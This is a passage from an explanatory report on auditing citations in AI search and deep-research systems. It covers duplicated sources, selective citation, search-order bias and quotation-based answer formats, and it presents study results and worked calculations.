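2. Do at least two of the cited sources support it?
3. Do those sources trace back to at least two independent origins?
4. If the sources disagree, does the answer acknowledge it?
5. Is the conclusion no wider than the evidence or, if the sources disagree, does the answer attribute each position to its source?
6. If they disagree, does the answer weigh their authority, how recent they are and their consistency?

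Of the 256 answers, 85 (33.2%) failed the third question. Another 32 (12.5%) failed the fourth because they missed a conflict between sources. The 12.5% probably understates the problem, because 112 answers had failed an earlier question and weren't checked against the fourth. Of the 144 that were checked, 22% missed a conflict.

The 33.2% is not an error rate. A single official record can be enough to establish a date, and citing three copies of it does no harm to a reader who only wants the date. Citing copies misleads readers when they judge how well established a disputed claim is by counting its citations.

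News is especially prone to duplication. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-copies and found that 18.9% closely matched an article from another outlet. This is a lower bound because many of the matching articles were outside the sample. Usually, the outlets had printed the same news-agency story, had the same owner or had licensed the same content.

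Text matching finds this kind of copying easily, but it fails once somebody rewords the copy. The researchers' detector linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to the original, but none of the 200 articles that a language model had reworded. They therefore tried a second test, which looks at names, dates, amounts and quoted passages. If $E(o)$ is the set of these in the earlier article and $E(r)$ the set in the later one, the novelty of the later article is

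$$N(r \mid o) = \frac{|E(r) \setminus E(o)|}{|E(r)|},$$

the share of its items that the earlier article doesn't contain. With a threshold of 0.4, below which an article counts as a copy, the test caught 91% of the rewrites by phi4, a small open model. It wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports on the same event.

The test did much worse on ordinary journalism. Of 63 pairs of articles that drew on the same source, it flagged only 17%, because journalists tend to add names and figures of their own. B would probably pass as independent for the same reason if its reporter had interviewed a hospital manager and the app's maker. A person has to notice that A and B describe the same 120 nurses, the same eight weeks and the same 22 minutes. For scientific papers, the signs include shared authors, the same number of participants, overlapping recruitment dates and the same trial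 registration number.

Independence is also a matter of degree. Two studies by one laboratory on different patients provide separate data, but they may share a faulty method. An auditor can count them as two lines of evidence and note what they have in common.

LLM judges do not reliably discount copies. Metales and colleagues showed four models false claims about invented people, so the models could not rely on prior knowledge. The share of false claims that phi4 accepted rose from 21% with one report to 90% with three identical reprints from different outlets. For Llama 3.2, a smaller model, it rose from 6% to 71%. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no significant rise for identical copies, but it accepted every false claim that came in three different wordings.

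Giving the judge a note that all the reports were reprints of one story didn't solve the problem. The note had little effect on the two smaller models, while Gemini 2.5 Pro responded by accepting none of the claims, including the true ones. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) cites two earlier studies that found a model may identify that sources share an origin without using this in its judgment.

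Removing the copies before the judge sees the evidence works better. In a simulated news stream, showing the judges only one report from each group of copies reduced the share of copied lies they accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points. The judges were older or small models, and the best ones at the end of 2026 may do better, but removing duplicates first takes little effort.

### Comparing cited and available evidence

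Suppose the candidate pool contains 20 equally good, independent documents. Eight favour the claim and 12 don't, but all five that the answer cites favour it. If the system had chosen five at random, the chance of this would be

$$\frac{8}{20}\times\frac{7}{19}\times\frac{6}{18}\times\frac{5}{17}\times\frac{4}{16} = \frac{\binom{8}{5}}{\binom{20}{5}} = \frac{56}{15{,}504} \approx 0.4\%.$$

The first fraction is the chance that the first document chosen is favourable. The second is the chance that the next one is too, with seven favourable documents left among 19, and so on.

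The calculation gives much weaker evidence of selection when the answer cites fewer documents. If it cites only two, chosen at random, both would be favourable 15% of the time. Documents that repeat the same study also have to be counted as one before the calculation. Suppose the five cited documents rest on just two studies, and the pool of 20 rests on 12 studies, five of them favourable. The chance that two studies chosen at random are both favourable is then $5/12 \times 4/11$, which is again 15%, so most of the apparently strong evidence of selection disappears.

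Even a result of 0.4% is only a reason to investigate. It makes random choice an unlikely explanation, but a system should not choose its sources at random. A good writer prefers large trials to small ones and original reports to news stories. Suppose that only six of the 20 documents are randomised trials, and that five of those six favour the claim. A system that cited five of the six trials at random would cite the five favourable ones 17% of the time. If the sixth trial had a serious flaw, leaving it out would be the right choice.

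To tell whether documents were omitted because of their quality or their results, the auditor should rate the quality of each document without knowing its results, for example by reading only the methods section. An auditor who has seen the results can too easily find a flaw in every inconvenient study. If the omitted documents are as good as the cited ones, the auditor has found selective citation.

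An auditor who runs this test on 300 similar claims should expect about one result this extreme by chance. The pool can also be biased, since researchers may never have published some negative results.

### Presentation also affects citations

A system sometimes chooses one document over another for reasons unrelated to quality or to which side the document supports. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) took 113 pairs of documents that a GPT-5.4 search agent had retrieved together. Both documents in each pair appeared to support the same fact, and a human reviewer later confirmed this for 103 pairs. They rewrote one document in each pair twice, once as continuous prose and once as structured text with headings and lists. For each version, they had the model regenerate its answer with the rest of its input unchanged.

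The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer than the prose version (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.84). In one case, two pages contained the same rule about how long a passport must remain valid. The rewritten page received no citations as prose and three or four when structured. The effect on whether the model cited a document at all was less clear (4.5 percentage points, interval −1.4 to 10.4). Presentation therefore changed how prominent a source was in the answer, but the experiment doesn't establish that it determines which sources are cited. The two versions also differed somewhat in wording, so headings and lists may not explain the whole effect.

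The order of search results had at most a small effect on which documents the agent cited. When the researchers swapped the two documents in a pair, the higher position raised the chance of a citation by 7.9 percentage points in the main experiment and had no effect in a second set of pairs. The agent cited 85.1% of documents that it first saw in first place and 42.8% of those it first saw in fifth, but that gap also reflects page quality, because search engines put better pages first.

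Lopsided citations can also be due to chance. When the model generated an answer again from identical input, 15% of its decisions about whether to cite a document changed. An auditor who finds lopsided citations should therefore repeat the run a few times before looking for another cause.

### DeepTRACE

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited nine configurations of public AI search and deep research systems with 303 questions. Of these, 168 were debate questions, many with a built-in slant, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" Six of the audit's eight measures are similar to earlier checks: overconfidence, relevance, uncited sources, unsupported statements, citation accuracy and citation thoroughness (the share of all possible correct citations that the answer includes).

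The other two measures, one-sidedness and source necessity, are directly relevant to selective citation. An answer to a debate question counts as one-sided unless it contains at least one statement for and one against the position in the question. Source necessity is meant to measure the share of listed sources that an answer needs to support all its supported statements. If two sources support exactly the same statements, the answer needs only one of them.

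| Deep research system | Sources listed, on average | One-sided answers | Listed sources that were needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18.3 | 54.7% | 87.5% |
| YouChat | 57.2 | 63.1% | 63.2% |
| Perplexity | 7.7 | 63.1% | 5.5% |
| Gemini | 33.2 | 80.1% | 33.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 94.8% | 31.2% |

These results are from 27 August 2025. The companies have since replaced the systems, so the rates are a useful record of the problem but not a guide to current products.

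The one-sidedness measure is crude because it ignores the balance of the evidence. A long report can pass with a single opposing sentence, and an answer that correctly rejects a false premise can fail. The researchers' example of GPT-5 answering two opposite versions of the same debate question is more telling, because each answer supported the side its question implied. Two opposite one-sided answers can't both reflect the balance of the evidence, so asking a question both ways is a good test that doesn't require a candidate pool.

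A low figure for source necessity can mean that many listed sources support nothing in the answer, or that several support the same statements. In the second case, the extra sources may be copies or independent studies that confirm each other. If a second trial had repeated A's result with different nurses, it would count as redundant under this measure, although it would be the most valuable source to add.

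The exact figures may also be unreliable. The researchers compute necessity with a minimum vertex cover, a method from graph theory that solves a slightly different problem. If two sources each support the same two statements, the method counts either both sources as necessary or neither, although one would be enough. GPT-5's 87.5% is also identical to its scores for relevance and citation thoroughness, which would be an odd coincidence. The large differences between systems are more informative than any single percentage.

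### Concentration of sources

Counting how often a system cites the same websites can also reveal narrow sourcing. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity with 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The answers cited 26,266 different pages on 7,675 web domains. The 25 most cited domains received 23.8% of all citations, while 59.1% of domains received only one. The Gini index, which is 0 when every domain gets the same number of citations and close to 1 when a few get nearly all of them, was 0.68.

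Citing a few websites heavily is weak evidence of selective citation. Government websites accounted for a third of the citations to the top 25 domains, and relying on official sources is often right. The number of websites cited also doesn't show how many independent sources there are, because one website can host many independent studies and 50 small websites can repeat the same press release.

The small websites may deserve more suspicion. Allaham and Diakopoulos ran an AI-text detector on the 19,154 pages whose text they could extract. It classed about 16% as AI-generated, nearly all of them outside the top 25 domains. The true share may be higher, because the detector missed 31% of articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. A page that a model has written from other pages is likely to repeat their evidence in new words, which text matching misses. The study didn't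 trace where the pages got their content, so the number of copies is unknown.

### How early findings steer a search

Research agents have a further source of bias, because what they read first affects what they look for next. An early document in favour of a claim can lead the agent to search with similar words, open more documents on the same side, and stop before it finds any on the other. The final report may be faithful to everything the agent read and still be one-sided.

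*Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) demonstrated this with a public agent called Open Deep Research, which searched fixed pools of documents on 36 debate topics. In each pair of runs, the agent started from the same state with the same first query, but supporting documents ranked first in one run and opposing documents ranked first in the other. By the fourth search, the agent had written different queries in 64% of the pairs and chosen a different sequence of documents in 75%.

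They also developed a correction. Each document has a score from −1 (against the claim) to +1 (for it), and the aim is to estimate the average score of the whole candidate pool from the few documents that the agent opened. It works as follows:

1. Before the search, a model predicts the score of every document in the pool. The average prediction is $\bar m$.
2. During the search, the system logs the probability $p_t$ of choosing the document that it opened in round $t$, and the probability $s_t$ of the search getting that far.
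3. For each opened document, the auditor takes the difference between its actual score $Y_t$ and its predicted score $m_t$. Dividing by $N p_t s_t$, where $N$ is the size of the pool, gives less weight to documents that the agent was likely to open.
4. The auditor averages these weighted differences over the maximum number of rounds $K$ and adds a fraction $\lambda$ of the result to $\bar m$.

In symbols, and leaving out a step that keeps the result between −1 and +1, the estimate is

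$$\hat\theta = \bar m + \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_t \frac{Y_t - m_t}{N p_t s_t}.$$

The fraction $\lambda$ is included because a few documents with large weights can make the estimate unstable. Suppose the pool has 20 documents, every predicted score is 0, and the agent always opens two. Choosing at random would give each document a 5% chance in each round. The agent first opens a favourable document that had a 10% chance, so its score of +1 is multiplied by 0.5. It then opens an opposing document that had a 2.5% chance, so its score of −1 is multiplied by 2. The weighted average is $(0.5 - 2)/2 = -0.75$, whereas the unweighted average is 0. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the estimate is about −0.38.

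The next table gives the results for the public agent, using the first two documents that it opened in each run.

| | Average of documents read | Predictions alone | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error against the pool average | 0.573 | 0.240 | 0.229 |
| Change when the ranking is reversed | 0.585 | 0 | 0.075 |
| Wrong category (for, neutral or against) | 49.1% | 33.3% | 31.0% |

Compared with averaging the documents read, the correction reduced the error in the auditor's estimate of the balance of evidence in the pool by 60.1% and the estimate's sensitivity to document order by 87.2%. The agent's searches and reports stayed the same, so neither figure is a reduction in the bias of its reports.

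Most of that improvement came from the predictions, which don't use the search results. Their error was 0.240, only slightly above the corrected estimate's 0.229. In a separate test on the same topics with up to ten rounds, a simpler method had a lower error than the correction (0.243 against 0.310). It moved the average of the documents read towards a typical answer. The correction was more useful on questions from medical reviews, where its error was lower than that of the predictions, but only 9.2% lower than that of the average of the documents read.

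The method also requires a known pool and logged probabilities, which outside auditors of a commercial agent will rarely have. If the agent had no chance of opening some documents, the auditor can only give a range for the pool's average. For example, if the agent couldn't open 30% of the pool and the rest averages 0.4, the true average could be anywhere from −0.02 to 0.58.

Finally, the correction can't measure how much the search affected what the agent read. If it works perfectly, two runs over the same pool give the same estimate, however much the agent's reading differed between them. To measure the effect, someone has to change the search and run the agent again, as Xiao and colleagues did when they reversed the ranking.

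### The risk of false balance

Requiring contrary evidence could push writers towards false balance, which *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as presenting an established finding and a fringe rejection of it as comparably credible. A report that gave equal space to both sides on whether vaccines work would mislead readers more than one that cited only the evidence that they do.

DeepTRACE's measure of one-sidedness is open to this objection because it rewards any answer with a statement on each side. Comparing an answer's citations with a candidate pool avoids the objection because it doesn't assume that the two sides are equal. If 19 of 20 equally good documents support a claim, five chosen at random would all support it 75% of the time, so an answer with five supporting citations and no opposing ones gives no cause for concern. An answer that cited one document on each side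 would wrongly suggest that the pool is evenly split. This false balance is also a form of selective citation, which the same comparison can detect.

The comparison depends on how the auditor weights the documents. Counting every web page equally would favour whichever side publishes most. Xiao and colleagues weight documents equally in their tests, but their method also allows weights for quality and duplicates, provided the auditor sets them in advance.

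It is harder to decide when a finding is established enough for a writer to leave out the dissent. The number of papers that state the finding is a poor guide. At least 200 articles presented the β-amyloid claim as likely or established, but when Greenberg traced it to the primary data, four papers supported it, all from one laboratory, and six did not. The evidence that the climate is warming, by contrast, comes from many separate sets of measurements by different groups. A writer can leave out the opposing side on warming, but should at least mention the six papers when citing the β-amyloid claim.

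## Producing text that keeps the three apart

Developers can save auditors much of this work by controlling how a system writes its answers. They can have it mark copied words, make miscopying nearly impossible, show the source passage beside each claim, or label the model's own conclusions. These designs all start from sources the system has already chosen, so none prevents selective citation.

### Copied spans joined by free text

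In a semi-extractive answer, the facts are in marked spans copied from the sources, and short stretches of free text join them into readable prose. Schuster, Lelkes and colleagues (2023), in *SEMQA*, introduced this format for questions that need several sources. For the sleep trials, it might give:

> In one trial, [A: nurses who used the app slept 22 minutes longer per night], but a larger trial found [C: no effect].

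Each span has its own source label, so a reader can see which part came from A and which from C. Two citations at the end of the sentence wouldn't show that.

Schuster and colleagues had Google's model PaLM 2 answer questions in this semi-extractive format and in ordinary prose with citations, and asked people to rate the answers. The raters found the semi-extractive answers slightly less fluent but more correct, and their citations more helpful. Raters also took less than half as long per word to rate the semi-extractive answers, but these were generally longer, so the time saved per answer was smaller. Answers people wrote in the same format scored almost perfectly for fluency, so the model's lower fluency seems to come from the model and not the format.

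The format may also help the model answer correctly. When the researchers replaced the marked spans in the prompt's examples with citations at the end of each sentence, the model's score for finding the right short answers fell from 45.3 to 39.0.

The marks alone guarantee very little, because the model generates the brackets and the words inside them. It can alter the words, as the three small models that Signé and colleagues tested often did. It can also leave facts outside the brackets. When PaLM 2 was asked who played the Beast in *Beauty and the Beast*, it marked the actors' names but not the years of the productions, which it should also have quoted.

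### Blocking every word that is not in the source

Constrained decoding takes away the model's freedom to alter a copied span. Signé and colleagues built a version that works with any model whose token scores the developer can change. It runs as follows:

1. The model writes freely until it generates an opening bracket.
2. The program takes the words written since the bracket and finds every place where they occur in the supplied passages. It lists the tokens that come next in those places.
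3. The model scores every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
4. The program sets the score of every token to minus infinity, except for the listed tokens and the closing bracket.
5. The program picks the next token from those that remain, and repeats steps 2 to 4 until the model closes the bracket. The model then writes freely again.

A score of minus infinity becomes a probability of zero, and the other probabilities grow in proportion so that they still add up to 1. If $p(v)$ is the model's original probability for token $v$, and $A$ is the set of allowed tokens including the closing bracket, the new probability of an allowed token is

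$$p'(v) = \frac{p(v)}{\sum_{a \in A} p(a)}.$$

Suppose the only passage is the extract from source A, each word is one token, and the model has written "[slept 22 minutes". The probabilities here are invented:

| Next token | Before the constraint | After the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| more | 50% | 0% |
| longer | 30% | 75% |
| extra | 10% | 0% |
| ] | 10% | 25% |

The model's most likely next word was "more", but the passage continues with "longer", so the model can only write "longer" or end the quotation. If the quotation reaches the end of the passage, the program adds the closing bracket.

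With the constraint, between 98.1% and 100% of the bracketed spans were verbatim for all three models on every test set. The few failures seem to happen because a model sometimes generates "[S" as a single token, which the program doesn't recognise as an opening bracket, so the constraint never starts. A verbatim check on the finished answer would catch these cases.

Text copied exactly from a source can still be the wrong text to quote. On a medical multiple-choice test, the constraint raised the share of Mistral-Nemo's spans that exactly matched the correct answer from 30.9% to 41.5%, but Qwen3-4B's share fell slightly, from 53.3% to 51.4%. On questions about aviation and space with four irrelevant passages added, the overlap between Mistral-Nemo's spans and the correct ones fell from 0.516 to 0.390.

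Fluency suffered little on average. Over four test sets, the ROUGE-L score for matching wording changed from 0.447 to 0.445 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.472 to 0.461 for Qwen3-4B, and from 0.435 to 0.444 for Mistral-Nemo. The loss was larger on medical questions with free-form answers, where quoting leaves less room to summarise. These scores are only a rough measure of readability, and the researchers suggest adding a human evaluation. The method was also slower, taking 6.0 to 6.6 seconds per answer on the free-form medical questions, compared with 1.6 to 2.5 seconds without the constraint.

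The guarantee covers only the words inside the brackets. The model could still write "The app helped [reduce sick leave]", because the extract contains those three words in the phrase "did not reduce sick leave". It could also put a false statement entirely outside the brackets. The constraint only requires the words to match one of the supplied passages, so if a developer adds source labels, the program has to check that the words occur in the passage named. If the program that extracted the text from a PDF merged two columns, the model will copy the mistake.

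### Choosing quotations before writing

A system can choose its quotations first and write from them, add citations as it writes, or finish the answer and then look for citations.

Worledge and colleagues compared systems that start from quotations with systems that add citations afterwards. In one, GPT-4 built an answer out of quotations, rewrote it more concisely, and cited the quotations that supported each new sentence. In another, GPT-4 answered without any sources, and a Google tool then matched its sentences to web pages. The researchers checked samples of citations from both and found irrelevant or insufficient sources, or claims taken out of context, in 23 of 998 citations (2.3%) from the first system and 34 of 193 (17.6%) from the second.

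The errors also differed. In the system that added citations afterwards, two-thirds of the errors came from matching keywords. For instance, it cited a page about the style of documents from a standards organisation to support a sentence about the purpose of plain English, because the wording was similar. When the system started with quotations, the most common error was a sentence slightly more specific than its source.

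The system that started with quotations also assigned its final citations after rewriting, but it could choose only from the quotations it had based its text on. That short list may explain much of its advantage. If so, a developer could get a similar benefit by limiting any citation step to the passages the writing model used.

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, recommend citing afterwards for most high-stakes uses. They compared it with citing during writing, using four methods of each kind. Apart from one method with its own small model, everything ran on Llama-3.1-8B. None of the methods chose quotations first, so the recommendation doesn't contradict Worledge and colleagues' results. The table gives the results that the researchers highlight:

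| Test | During writing: coverage | During writing: correctness | Afterwards: coverage | Afterwards: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (open questions) | 37% | 21% | 75% | 42% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 65% | 12% | 78% | 12% |
| REASONS (scientific sentences) | 97% | 27% | 99% | 26% |
| FEVER (factual claims) | 27% | 94% | 74% | 75% |

Correctness combines precision and recall against a reference list of citations, so a good source that isn't on the list counts as wrong. The paper defines coverage almost as it defines recall, as the share of the reference citations that appear in the answer. But the two must differ, because a correctness of 94% on FEVER requires a recall of at least 89%, and coverage was 27%. It's therefore hard to know what the differences in coverage mean.

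Two experts from a university library checked 100 answers for each method and test. They found that the cited evidence supported every claim in 78% of the answers with citations added after writing and 69% of those with citations added during writing. Citations that were invented or outside the reference set appeared in 37% and 41% of the answers, respectively.

These results modestly favour adding citations after writing, at least for a small model. They don't isolate the effect of timing, because the methods also search for evidence in different ways. On FEVER, giving the model search results raised the correctness of citing during writing from 27% to 77%.

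### Returning the source passage itself

A program can also copy the passage so that the model never has to reproduce it. Simon Willison, who writes about software and language models, describes an early version of this by Matt Yeung called Deterministic Quoting. Anthropic now offers a similar feature to developers who use its Claude models. According to the documentation, Anthropic's *Citations*, it works in three steps:

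1. The program splits each document that the developer supplies into sentences.
2. Claude writes an answer in blocks, and outputs a pointer to one or more consecutive sentences for each claim that it cites.
3. The program follows the pointer and returns the passage and its position alongside the claim.

In the documentation's example, the claim "the grass is green" comes with the passage "The grass is green." and its position, characters 0 to 20 of the document. A developer can then show the claim in the answer and display the passage when the reader clicks on the claim. For PDF files, the position is a page number. The feature can't cite images or scanned pages without extractable text.

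Anthropic guarantees that the pointers lead to real places in the supplied documents, which rules out invented sources and altered passages, but it doesn't guarantee that the cited passage supports the claim. The claim is still in the model's own words, and any text it puts in quotation marks must be checked word for word against the source. Some claims may have no citation. In its documentation, Anthropic warns developers who extract a list of values from a document that they have to check for themselves that every value has a citation.

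Returning whole sentences, unlike constrained decoding, prevents a passage from starting partway through a sentence. If Claude wrote that the app reduced sick leave and cited source A, the reader would see "The app did not reduce sick leave", not just the words after "not". But the reader may still miss a condition in the next sentence. Zhang and colleagues found that exact quotations often support only part of a claim, and a pointer to too few sentences has the same problem.

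There is little public evidence on how well the feature chooses passages. In its announcement, Anthropic (2025) reported that the feature increased recall by up to 15% over most systems that developers had built themselves, but gave few details of this internal test. Endex, a company that builds agents for financial firms, reported in the same announcement that invented sources and formatting problems had fallen from 10% to 0%, which is plausible because valid pointers prevent these errors.

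### Labelling the model's own inferences

Copied passages do little to support a synthesis, because no passage contains it. Labeling the conclusion with a word such as "inference" can at least show readers that it is the model's own.

Wei and colleagues had models add a tag to each sentence as they wrote it. The tag lists the source sentences used and labels each link as quotation, compression or inference. A link counts as correct only if the document, the sentence and the label all match the reference answer. GPT-5 scored 17.9 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42.9 on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall. Qwen3-8B scored 32.5, and the researchers raised its score to 51.2 by training it on tagged answers and then rewarding correct tags and good answers.

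These scores probably understate how useful the tags are, because a tag that points to a different sentence with the same fact counts as wrong. The trained model scored 92.4 when the researchers checked only whether it had named the right documents, so most of its errors were in choosing the sentence or the label.

Training for better labels can make the answers worse. When Wei and colleagues rewarded only the tags, the tag score rose further, to 60.3, but the answers became much less similar to the reference answers (a BLEU score of 24.6, compared with 42.2). They had to reward both the tags and the answers to get usable text.

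Adding the labels afterwards isn't clearly easier. GPT-4o missed more than half of the inferences in Zhu and colleagues' dataset even with search results, and three-quarters without them. With search results, its most common mistake was to label an inference as compression. This is more harmful than the reverse, because a reader will take the model's conclusion for a summary of the sources.

In both studies, the "quotation" label also covers text that isn't an exact copy, so quotation marks and a verbatim check are still needed. Wei and colleagues asked people to score the answers and tags, but didn't test whether ordinary readers notice the labels or treat an inference with more caution.

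A cautious developer could let a program assign the labels it can verify. The program would label text "quotation" if it passes a verbatim check, "sourced claim" if a judge finds that one source supports it, and "not found in any single source" otherwise. The last label covers both syntheses and mistakes. The model can still explain how it reached a conclusion.

### Two repairs to a research agent

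Labels don't help if a statement has already lost its source in a research agent's notes. Hirsch and colleagues tried two small changes to AI-Q, both aimed at the orchestrator, which writes the final report.

The researchers replaced the notes the orchestrator normally works from with snippets extracted from the pages those notes cited, because the snippets had the fewest mistakes.

*Adding an instruction.* They left the notes alone but told the orchestrator: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations."

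The table shows the results on 50 research questions, with standard errors for the citation scores. The last column is an LLM-based score for report quality.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% ± 3.9 | 87.6% ± 3.0 | 52.6 |
| With snippets | 69.7% ± 4.1 | 94.1% ± 2.0 | 52.4 |
| With the instruction | 69.6% ± 3.2 | 91.0% ± 2.3 | 52.6 |

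Both changes improved both scores without a visible loss of quality, but the gain of about 5 points in recall could be due to chance. Its standard error would be 5 to 6 points if the three versions had answered separate sets of questions. They answered the same questions, so the true uncertainty may be smaller, but the paper reports no test of the differences. The changes take so little work that they are worth trying anyway. The two together might do better than either alone, but the researchers tested them only separately.

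After the instruction, citation mistakes fell from 70% to 60% of the orchestrator's errors, and the other 40% were hallucinations. This makes sense, since telling a model to use only cited information doesn't stop it from misstating that information. About three in ten statements still lacked full support under either change.

### What readers gain and lose

The best direct evidence on how these formats affect readers comes from a human evaluation by Worledge and colleagues, in which 31 people judged seven systems' answers to 480 questions. The questions were Google searches, similar searches with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader, puzzles that combine several sources, and requests for medical advice.

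| System | How it produces an answer | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | Lists passages from the sources | 236 |
| Quoted | Joins exact quotations with a few words | 57 |
| Paraphrased | Rewrites the quoted answer without dropping anything | 60 |
| Entailed | Shortens the quoted answer and may draw conclusions from it | 33 |
| Abstractive | Improves the quoted answer with added information | 38 |
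| GPT-4 with Google's citation tool | Answers first and cites afterwards | 34 |
| Google Gemini | Answers in its public app, with some citations added afterwards | 48 |

People found answers more useful the further the answers moved from quotation. The paper reports that perceived usefulness rose by more than 200% from the extractive system to GPT-4 with the citation tool. An average of ratings from 1 to 3 can't rise by more than 200%, so the researchers presumably rescaled it, and the direction of the change is more informative than the figure. The ratings also don't measure whether the answers were true, because the raters often couldn't judge that.

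Over the same range, the share of sentences with full citation support fell by more than half, to 43.4%. For Gemini it was 15.0%. People also took longer to check each sentence. Rewording the quotations alone added more than 40% to the time, and sentences from GPT-4 with the citation tool took up to three times as long as quoted ones. One reason is that those sentences had 3.1 citations each on average, against 1.2 in the quoted answers. The number of citations isn't the whole explanation, because Gemini's sentences had only one each and were still slower to check than those of the five systems that started with quotations or passages.

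Part of this trade-off comes from how the researchers built the systems. They told the abstractive system to add information but let it cite only the original quotations, so its citation recall was bound to fall. The systems with the lowest recall and the longest checking times added at least some of their citations after generating the text. The entailed system did much better. Gemini's recall was more than 80% lower than the entailed system's, which implies that the entailed system's recall was above 75%, yet people found Gemini and the entailed system about equally useful. A developer can therefore let a system depart somewhat from quotation and still keep most of the citation support.

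How useful quotations are also depends on the kind of question. Rewording made answers for third-graders more useful, since few web pages suit children that age. For puzzles, only the systems that could state a conclusion improved on the quotations. Quoted medical answers did fairly well. Only 25 of the 129 sampled got less than the top rating for usefulness, and 20 of those were too long.

The systems date from 2024, so their exact rates are of little use for judging current products. Later work suggests that exact copying is now nearly solved, because developers can enforce it as Signé and colleagues did, and the best models in Zhang and colleagues' 2026 test rarely misquoted when told to be exact. Supporting every part of a freely written sentence is still difficult, as AI-Q's recall shows. Neither Signé and colleagues nor Hirsch and colleagues measured how quickly readers can check the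 results, so the threefold difference in checking time may have shrunk or grown.

### Matching the format to the use

Worledge and colleagues recommend choosing a format by how serious an error would be and how much the source text needs to change. For brainstorming or a slogan, errors matter little and nobody needs the sources' exact words, so free text without citations is fine. The choice is harder when an error would be serious.

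A system that answers from maintenance manuals should quote them exactly. Signé and colleagues designed their method for aircraft maintenance, where paraphrasing an approved procedure may make the work non-compliant. The manuals are already written for the people who use them, so rewording gains little. Returning the whole step, with any attached warning, would be safest, because a constraint that applies word by word lets the model stop quoting too early. The system also has to show which manual and revision the step comes from, since an exactly quoted torque setting is still dangerous if it is for the wrong aircraft.

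For medical advice, the right format depends on the reader. A doctor reading case studies or a patient's history can work from quotations. Patients often need plainer language, so sourced claims with the source passage one click away suit them better. Doses, time limits and exclusions should stay in the source's exact words, and the passage shown should include all the conditions on the advice. An expert still has to check the answer, because a plain-language paraphrase can leave out a condition and still look right.

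A literature review needs all three kinds of statement. Quotations are useful while a researcher finds papers and decides which to read, but a review made only of quotations would leave its readers to draw the conclusions. The findings of individual papers work well as sourced claims, written from passages chosen in advance. Quotations are best kept for definitions and disputed wording. The writer should present conclusions about the field as their own, citing each premise where it first appears. The researcher also has to search for papers that disagree, since even a perfectly labelled review can leave them out.
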